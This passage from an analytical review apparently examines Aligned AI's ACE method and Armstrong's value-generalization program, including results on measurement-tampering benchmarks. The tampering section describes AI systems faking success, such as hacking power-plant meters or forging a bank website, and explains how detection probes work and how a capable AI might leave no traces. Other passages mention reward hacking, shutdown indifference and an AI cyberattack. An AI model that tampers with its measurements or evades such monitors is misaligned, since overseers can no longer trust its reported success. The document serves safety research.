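| D-BAT | 60.2 ± 19.4 | 68.7 ± 1.5 | 33.1 ± 23.4 |

ACE's clearest success is its background accuracy, which was 17.8 points higher than that of DivDis. The exceptions make backgrounds hard to learn. If a water bird appears on land, a head that correctly recognizes the land is penalized, because the label describes the bird. When the researchers gave the second head true background labels instead, ACE's background accuracy rose by only about 4 points, to 94.8 percent, while that of DivDis rose from 72.9 to 92.4 percent.

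For someone who only wants to classify birds, ACE's advantage over DivDis is less certain. ACE led by 3.2 points on the worst combination, but the DivDis score typically varied by about 8 points between runs. Daniels and colleagues call ACE's worst-case accuracy "substantially higher" in their text and "comparable" in their table caption. "Comparable" fits the results better. DivDis had also reached 82.4 percent on the worst combination in its developers' own test, which used the version of Waterbirds without exceptions. That version should be harder, so differences in training and tuning may have lowered the DivDis score here.

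With a bound of 0.1, ACE did hardly better on the worst combination than ordinary training did, but this bound was probably well below the true mix rate. In the filtered version of Waterbirds, about half of the unlabeled images are conflicts by default, and the original version is probably similar. A bound of 0.1 makes ACE select about six images from each batch of 64, although about 32 images in the batch may be conflicts, so a cautious bound can leave most of the conflicts unused.

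D-BAT did worse than ordinary training at recognizing birds. Its accuracy rose from 60.2 to 89.6 percent when the researchers supplied background labels. They suggest that its first network then learned a cleaner concept of background, which made it more useful to train the second network to disagree with the first.

### Telling real successes from faked readings

An AI running a power plant could satisfy operators who watch the electricity meters either by generating electricity or by hacking the meters. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, introduced four datasets for testing whether a detector can tell such tampering from real success.

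Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements are always right, and an untrusted part, where they are sometimes faked. A case with all good measurements is a real positive if the outcome is also good, and a fake positive if the outcome is bad. The detector's score is the probability that it rates a random real positive above a random fake one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

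In the trusted examples, the outcome is good exactly when the measurements look good, but this doesn't hold in some of the untrusted ones. Clean air and sensor readings are related in the same way in Armstrong's carbon dioxide example.

Daniels and colleagues used two of the four datasets:

- *Diamond in a Vault* consists of short computer programs. Each begins with a diamond in a vault, and lines of code attributed to a "protector" and a "robber" then change the contents. Three measurements check for a diamond's shine, its hardness and its name. In one fake positive, the diamond is gone, but a rock of the same hardness remains and other lines have overwritten the checks for shine and name.
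- *Generated Stories* consists of stories by GPT-4 about an AI with a profit target. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find on the bank's website, in a call to the bank and in the transaction records. In one fake positive, the AI plans to forge the website. GPT-4 also judged whether the money was really there.

ACE used the trusted examples as its labeled data and the untrusted examples as its unlabeled data. Its strongest competitor was a method that Roger and colleagues call probing for evidence of tamper. A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's internal representation of each example. The method trains one to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements contradict each other, such as a vault that passes the shine test but fails the other two. These contradictions are traces of incomplete tampering, and the hope is that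 the probe will also recognize tampering that faked every measurement.

In tests by Daniels and colleagues, the probe scored 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories, averaged over eight runs. ACE came within 0.01 of the probe on the diamonds. On the stories, ACE trailed the probe but clearly beat DivDis and two simple baselines, one of which learned only from the trusted examples. DivDis also beat the baselines on both datasets.

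These results show that ACE can be useful outside image classification, but they depend on the details of the setup. Roger and colleagues had reported only 0.95 and 0.86 for the same probe. Daniels and colleagues suspect that random differences in the underlying network caused the discrepancy, and they warn against comparing the two sets of scores directly. On the stories, the probe's score differed by about 0.10 between the two teams' setups, far more than the difference between ACE and the probe on the diamonds.

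ACE also had two advantages that a developer might lack. First, its bound of 0.1 almost exactly matched the share of untrusted examples that were fake positives, which was about 10 percent. A developer who suspects tampering will not usually know how common it is. Second, ACE was given the information that only one pattern of disagreement was possible. DivDis has no way to use such information, which may explain some of ACE's lead over it. This advantage is realistic, however, since people often know which way a measurement is likely to be falsified.

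ACE may be preferable to the probe because it does not need contradictory measurements. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a post by the benchmark's creators, explains that their approach needs measurements detailed enough to reveal a failed tampering attempt, and that a single yes-or-no reading is not sufficient. ACE uses only the combined result in the trusted examples and ignores the measurements in the untrusted ones. Daniels and colleagues argue that it may therefore be useful against an AI skilled enough never to leave traces of failed tampering.

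Their experiment does not test that case directly, because both datasets contain contradictory measurements. In the diamond dataset, these make up 15 percent of the untrusted examples. Roger and colleagues note that their other two datasets, about altered texts and the correctness of computer programs, lack strong evidence of failed tampering. Those datasets would have tested the argument better, although they are also harder. On the program dataset, the probe did worse than the simple baselines.

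ACE may also have used more information than it appears to. The benchmark's detection methods start from a network already trained to predict the measurements, including those in the untrusted part. If ACE started from that network too, the untrusted measurements shaped its representation of the examples, even though its own loss never used them.

### What the limits would mean in use

Daniels and colleagues name the choice of bound as one of ACE's two fundamental limitations. On the four image datasets, they tested their method of inferring the bound from the loss on held-out images. The loss predicted the mix rate very well on the artificial combinations of pictures and digits, but only moderately well on the birds and portraits.

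To turn this into a rule, they chose the highest bound whose loss was still within the best 20 percent. They picked that cutoff after looking at the true mix rates and test results, which they call "oracle" information because a real user would not have it. The rule worked reasonably well on the data used to choose it, and they leave testing it elsewhere to future work. A company monitoring an AI would have to set the cutoff on old problems and hope that it suited the new one. The company would also have to train many versions of ACE, and perhaps repeat the process as conflicts became more common.

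The tests also leave out the low mix rates that matter most for early warning. The company originally aimed to detect an ambiguity from a single image, but the lowest rate in the main experiment was 10 percent. If 1 percent of new cases were conflicts, a batch of 64 would usually contain one or none. The main experiment also didn't include unlabeled data without conflicts. ACE with a positive bound always pushes its heads to disagree about something, so a monitor built on it could report a split between concepts when none had occurred. A high loss on held-out data might reveal the mistake, but nobody has measured how reliably it would.

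The other fundamental limitation is that heads can disagree over irrelevant features. The tampering task made this more likely because all its untrusted examples were harder, including those without tampering. A head might learn to react to complicated programs instead of missing diamonds. Such a detector would wrongly flag honest but unusual work and could miss tampering in a simple program. Asking a person to choose between the heads would not solve the problem if neither had learned the right concept. It could also hide the problem if the person labeled only a few examples and one head happened to get them right.

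### Evidence from outside the company

The 2025 tests did not include HappyFaces or CoinRun, so they cannot confirm the company's earlier scores. They do lend some support to its 2022 claim that a method designed for low mix rates could do better than DivDis at those rates, and they used datasets that other researchers also use.

The tests still come from people with an interest in the outcome. Aligned AI's two founders are among the six authors, as is Alexandre Maranhão, who also worked on the CoinRun paper. A grant from the US National Institute on Aging supplemented the company's funding. The paper reports results that do not favor ACE, such as its poor showing with a bound of 0.1 and its second place on the tampering task. That is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't replace a test by another team.

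Daniels and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint on September 9, 2025, and no peer-reviewed version appears to have followed by October 2026. The competing methods, DivDis by Lee and colleagues and D-BAT by Pagliardini and colleagues, were both peer reviewed and published at the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations. Other researchers do not appear to have published any independent test or substantial discussion of ACE.

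The tampering benchmark has not brought ACE much outside attention. One reader of *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* praised the project but was disappointed that so few researchers had taken it up, noting that the paper had only two citations at the time. The reader also doubted that people could build robust and redundant measurements for most of the important tasks they want AI to do. If the reader is right, a method that works with one measurement would be more valuable, but it would need testing on such tasks.

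Daniels and colleagues promised to release the code for their measurement predictors once the paper was accepted. A commenter on the benchmark post has shared a trained predictor and code for the diamond dataset. ACE's own code does not appear to be public, but the paper gives the loss, the network designs and most of the training settings, so an outside researcher could write a version of ACE and repeat the main comparisons.

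## From concept extrapolation to value generalization, 2024 to 2026

Aligned AI published a version of ACE but does not appear to have kept most of the other promises it made in 2023. By summer 2026, Armstrong was looking for people and money to pursue the same idea under a new name, value generalization. He defines it as an AI's ability to extend human values correctly to situations that neither the AI nor people have seen before.

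### The company's record

Aligned AI is a private limited company, incorporated in December 2021 and still active in 2024, according to the UK company register (Companies House, *Company Overview for ALIGNED AI LIMITED (13798390)*). Much of its published work outside ACE concerns language models. A 2023 press release, republished in Silicon Canals' *Aligned AI’s breakthrough enables AI systems to “think” in human-like concepts*, describes three tools: an open-source program from 2022 that checks requests to ChatGPT for attempts to get around its safety rules; EquitAI, which keeps gender bias out of a language model's text; and faAIr, which measures that bias. EquitAI and faAIr won a CogX prize in September 2023.

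The company returned to screening requests in *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (2025). In August 2025, Aligned AI announced "AI Chaperones" on the social network Bluesky, a system built on a language model that looks for signs that a user is forming a one-sided emotional bond with a chatbot and tries to prevent it. That November, Gorman started a podcast about the technology industry. These projects address real problems, but in 2022 the founders had planned to sell extrapolation itself.

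It is unclear whether anyone has bought ACE. An undated profile, EnSpire Oxford's *Rebecca Gorman, co-founder of Aligned AI*, credits her with co-developing ACE, EquitAI and a third method, ClassifAI, which it says "have become IP, patents, and products". It names no patent, customer or product that uses ACE, so it does not show what happened to the patent application that was pending in 2023. Gorman says in the interview that the company funded itself with its own resources and money from individual investors.

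In November 2023, Armstrong had said that ACE and several demonstrations would soon be available for testing, but no public version appears to have followed. He had also promised to explain how the company could choose the best reward without human feedback, but he does not appear to have done so. The closest thing to an explanation is the 2025 experiment on measurement tampering, which relied on the researchers knowing in advance how the measurements could be wrong.

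In his 2026 appeal for funding, Armstrong mentions results on goal misgeneralization that, to his knowledge, no other approach has achieved. He does not name the tests or give figures. He lists Aligned AI's research among the foundations of the new program. However, he proposes a new organization and does not explain how it would relate to Aligned AI.

### The same claim with a longer argument

Armstrong set out the program in a series of forum posts collected as *Value Generalisation Program*. In 2022, Armstrong and Gorman called value extrapolation "necessary and almost sufficient for alignment". Armstrong now makes nearly the same claim about value generalization, with a fuller argument for why it is necessary.

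*Value generalisation theory of change* starts from model splintering. People state goals such as "prevent human suffering" in terms of features of their world model, and nobody can define those features for every possible future. When the model splinters, the goal no longer has a definite meaning. A powerful AI makes this worse because it searches for unusual ways to score well, and unusual cases are where the score is most likely to differ from what people wanted. Armstrong counts most standard alignment failures as examples of splintering, including wireheading and using a proxy outside the conditions where it was a good one.

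The main addition since 2022 is Armstrong's claim of non-decomposability, that nobody can divide alignment into simpler problems and solve them one at a time. He worked for years on methods meant to do that. One of them makes an AI indifferent to being switched off. Such an AI won't resist shutdown, but it also won't protect the off switch, and it might melt the switch down to make a commemorative coin. People want an AI that respects the purpose of the switch, and in his view that already requires generalization.

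He makes the same point about human feedback. Suppose designers want an AI to act on the uncoerced answers of a well-informed person. Threatening the person with a gun is coercion. Saying "Do this or your child dies; no time to explain" also puts them under enormous pressure, but people would want to hear it if it were true and the AI had not engineered the emergency. Deciding which pressure is acceptable depends on most of a person's other values.

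These cases show that simple safety rules have gaps, but not that every useful safety method needs full value generalization. Armstrong allows that a method might work with only part of it, though he thinks it would have to bring in human judgment to fill the gaps. One candidate is scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people evaluate the work of stronger ones, for example by debating each other. Armstrong says he broke early versions several times. The flaws were easy to patch, but he concluded that failing to find a flaw in a heavily patched system is far from showing that it is safe.

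### Three kinds of generalization

Armstrong divides current and proposed approaches into three kinds:

- In naive generalization, a system applies its concepts to new cases exactly as it learned them.
- In guided generalization, people watch the system and keep correcting it, so the judgment comes from them.
- In explicit generalization, the system itself can extend its concepts reliably, and human oversight helps but is not essential.

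The ordinary CoinRun agent generalized naively when it ran past the coin. Researchers guide its generalization if they respond by adding levels with the coin elsewhere. The ACE agent falls between guided and explicit generalization, because the algorithm found the two candidate goals and a person chose one.

"Explicit" also means that the process is part of the AI's goals. Armstrong (2026) writes in *Value generalisation Theory of Change* that an AI may know what people would consider best and still not do it, a problem Soares had raised in 2022. Armstrong's answer is to build the mechanism into the goals from the beginning, so that the goals develop along with the AI's knowledge. He had already wanted this when he spoke on AXRP. In a reply to a commenter, he pointed to existing research on giving reinforcement learning agents uncertain goals. That research helps with an agent that pursues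 whatever reward function it is given, but it doesn't explain how to turn a trained network into such an agent, which was the part Soares found missing.

### Three steps, and how much of them ACE automated

Armstrong bases the method on how people handle unfamiliar situations, drawing on work by Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies expert judgment. An AI would have to

1. notice that a situation does not fit what it has learned, in a way that matters to its values;
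2. find the features that bear on the new situation;
3. weigh them to reach a verdict, and then repeat the process to criticize and improve the verdict.

The qualification about values in the noticing step matters because almost every situation is new in some respect. Armstrong's earlier measure of splintering made a similar allowance. The company's published experiments did not automate the noticing step. The HappyFaces data contained the conflict by design, and in CoinRun the researchers decided when the agent should look for a second goal. Armstrong thinks an AI that could reliably notice trouble and stop would be a useful product even without the other two steps.

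ACE came closest to automating the search for relevant features. It could separate a bird from its background, but it used many unlabeled examples, and the researchers set it to find two concepts. An AI assistant would often face a single situation to which a vast number of concepts might apply.

The earlier program mostly left the verdict to a person, or avoided one by mixing the candidates. Armstrong now believes that language models are already good at reaching verdicts, because they can compare how different moral theories would judge a case and explain the drawbacks of each. He worries that they accept whatever description of the case they receive, and a good verdict is worth little if the description is bad. A description that leaves out the central facts and dwells on minor ones can make a loving relationship sound like slavery, or slavery sound ideal.

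### Whether current models lack the ability

Armstrong claims more broadly that current language models, and any similar models, lack what he calls strong generalization, the mix of abilities that lets people pursue an objective in a new situation without losing track of what is going on. He thinks the models remix enormous amounts of training data in sophisticated ways, while engineers work around the missing ability.

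He illustrates this with an old story about Plato, who reportedly defined a human as a featherless biped. Diogenes answered by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong disguised the story and gave it to the language model Claude 5 Fable. In his version, a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. One listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this fellow isn't a real human, being small, pale and a bit stupid. Another listener objects that the fellow fits the definition. Armstrong asked the model who was right.

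Claude sided with the second listener. It mentioned Plato and recommended that the first listener find a plucked bird instead of grabbing his neighbor, but it did not consider that the small, pale fellow might be the bird. Armstrong admits that the word "fellow" is misleading, but says this was the point, since the prompt never stated that the fellow was human and a careful reader could have questioned that assumption.

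This is weak evidence of a difference between people and machines, because it comes from one prompt to one model and Armstrong reports no human answers for comparison. Many people would also take "one of his fellows" to mean a person. A commenter added that Diogenes's audience could see the chicken, whereas a language model gets only a few words. The commenter estimated that a phrase of five tokens (the units of text that a model processes) carries 83 bits of information. Armstrong agreed that a model connected to a good system for describing scenes could solve this case, but he expected the combination to fail somewhere else, because describing unfamiliar scenes correctly is itself an unsolved problem. He argued that self-driving cars still need human oversight for that reason.

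Benchmarks provide broader evidence, and Armstrong accepts that language models can succeed on almost any of them, including ones made of long tasks. He regards this as a puzzle because he thinks the models have not performed as well in the real world.

He argues that once researchers turn a problem into a benchmark, engineers can usually adapt an AI to solve it without giving it any wider ability, so the AI still fails in new situations after each fix. On the opposing view, as he describes it, benchmark scores would also rise, but because skills such as describing scenes are improving all the time and will eventually be good enough.

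Armstrong acknowledged in the comments that both sides can read the same evidence as strong confirmation. His position therefore needs a test that he would accept in advance. He proposes using public benchmarks while restricting the information and methods available to the algorithm, and he applies the same standard to his own work. He now writes that a well-trained image model could probably solve the company's tank problem simply because it had seen enough tanks and forests. Another commenter suggested household robots as a better test, because homes constantly produce new situations and robots have much less training data. The commenter thought language models generalize worse than people, but by less than many assume.

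The value-generalization program does not depend on whether current models generalize strongly. Armstrong believes the work becomes more urgent if they do. Tests of practical skill also omit his main concern, how an AI generalizes values. An agent can often discover from its environment whether it has completed a task, but an AI cannot observe whether it has extended "suffering" correctly to a new kind of mind.

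A further objection, from one commenter, is that training on human writing also copies human values, so a language model should already be able to extend those values about as far as people can, unless later training impairs this ability. The same commenter thought that people evolved to care about being known as cooperative, and behave less reliably when nobody is watching. If so, a faithful copy of human values would include that weakness.

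### What the work would consist of

One reader asked what the research would look like in practice, and whether Armstrong would collect transcripts of people reasoning about new moral problems and train a model on them. Armstrong said this was not the plan, but that he would not share all the details. He thought transcripts would help with weighing concepts but less with the earlier steps, because people notice that something is wrong, and see what matters, largely without putting it into words. He compared this to social and business skills, which people can improve with books but can't learn from books alone.

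The objection to relying on transcripts is reasonable, but it doesn't supply an alternative. When another commenter pointed out that human brains are neural networks too, Armstrong said there was "something structural" about how people generalize, and that he intended to use it. He has not published an algorithm for doing so.

The same commenter asked how anyone could verify that an AI's actions met its moral goals. Armstrong replied, "By construction and by design." He said that with a good theory of generalization and an algorithm that implements it, researchers could test, and to some extent prove, that an AI generalizes human values at least as well as any person would. He added that people can describe the usual failures, such as wireheading, and so can require the algorithm to avoid them.

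This answer assumes the theory that the program is supposed to produce. It also fits poorly with Armstrong's warning in *Value generalisation theory of change* that the rigor of formal alignment plans is an illusion, because a proof holds only while its definitions keep their meaning in the real world. A proof that an AI generalizes "as well as a human" would need a definition of generalizing well, and that definition could also splinter.

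### The risk of making AI more capable

Armstrong openly admits that a successful project would make AI systems more capable. His reasoning depends on the difference between generalizing values and generalizing knowledge. Suppose an agent describes the world with features F, has a goal U stated in those features, and then makes observations h that no longer fit its model. Generalizing its knowledge means finding better features:

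(F, h) → F*.

The new features have to help the agent achieve its original goal. Generalizing its values means finding a new statement of the goal as well:

(F, U, h) → (F*, U*).

For example, an agent in a boat-racing game may discover that circling endlessly earns the most points. Better knowledge is enough to find this trick, but the agent needs value generalization to work out that its designers did not want the trick.

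Knowledge is also easier to extend than values because the agent can drop a concept that stops being useful. Scientists refined the idea of heat and abandoned vitalism, the theory that living things contain a special life force. An AI told to prevent suffering cannot abandon the concept of suffering, even if its new model of the world works better without it.

Armstrong sees two reasons why a method for values would also improve knowledge. First, to extend a concept such as happiness, an AI has to learn how smiles, hormones, brain activity and people's own reports are related, and what could make them stop occurring together. Second, a method that can restate U after any change in the model could do the same for any other goal, including gaining resources. He plans to look for a version that doesn't increase capabilities, but isn't optimistic about finding one.

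When a commenter remarked that progress in capabilities does not automatically bring progress in values, Armstrong strongly agreed and called this the problem he wanted to solve. But he expects progress in values to bring progress in capabilities, and this worries him. The commenter did not expect Armstrong's research to add much to capabilities in practice.

Armstrong nevertheless wants to start early. He thinks AI could become very powerful without value generalization but could not become aligned without it, so someone will have to develop it eventually. A weaker system is easier to control while researchers test it, and less able to deceive them. Starting early would also let designers build the mechanism in instead of adding it to a finished system. He notes that the lack of strong generalization does not make current AI safe, and cites the cyberattack by OpenAI's own AI as an example.

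The case for starting early is good if values and capabilities improve together, but Armstrong's own premises suggest they may not. If knowledge is easier to generalize than values, a project that partly succeeds could produce the capability but little of the alignment. Working on weak systems limits the immediate harm, but others could apply the same method to stronger ones.

### Another company

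Armstrong gives this danger as one reason for founding a company again. In 2022, he and Gorman wanted a business mainly to get safety methods into other developers' products. Now Armstrong argues that a company is also better than a research institute at keeping a dangerous method secret. He says a company could license the method with conditions or use it in its own products first.

Armstrong has in mind a "pre-aligned" AI product, whose morality would grow with its abilities. It would tie its moral concept of a human, as someone whose interests count, to the concept of a human that it uses to understand the world. If a criminal asked such an AI to polish some emails, it might at first see this as copy-editing. As it learned more, it would realize that the emails defrauded real people, and the criminal could keep using it only by keeping it ignorant. Armstrong has not published a design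 that ties the two concepts together. Writing a convincing fraudulent email also may not require much knowledge of the world, so the idea offers less protection against email fraud than against crimes that need an AI to understand a whole operation.

Secrecy would also make the program harder to check, as it did with CoinRun in 2023. Armstrong promises academically rigorous solutions, demonstrations on toy problems and public benchmarks, and he would share failed attempts with other researchers. But he also says potentially dangerous research can't be public, so outsiders would be least able to examine the most successful results.

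To control the profit motive, he would give ownership of the company's inventions to an independent ethics board with the power to block their use. He doubts that this would be enough. He thinks OpenAI's experience shows that a board has little real power if the staff are ready to continue the work at a partner company. He also thinks he might be tempted to overrule a board that seemed too cautious. His remedy is a planned "pivot to immediate profit", in which the board would take the dangerous inventions out of the company and leave it to make money from safer ideas developed along the way. This would reduce the financial cost of stopping if the research had produced safer ideas that people would pay for.
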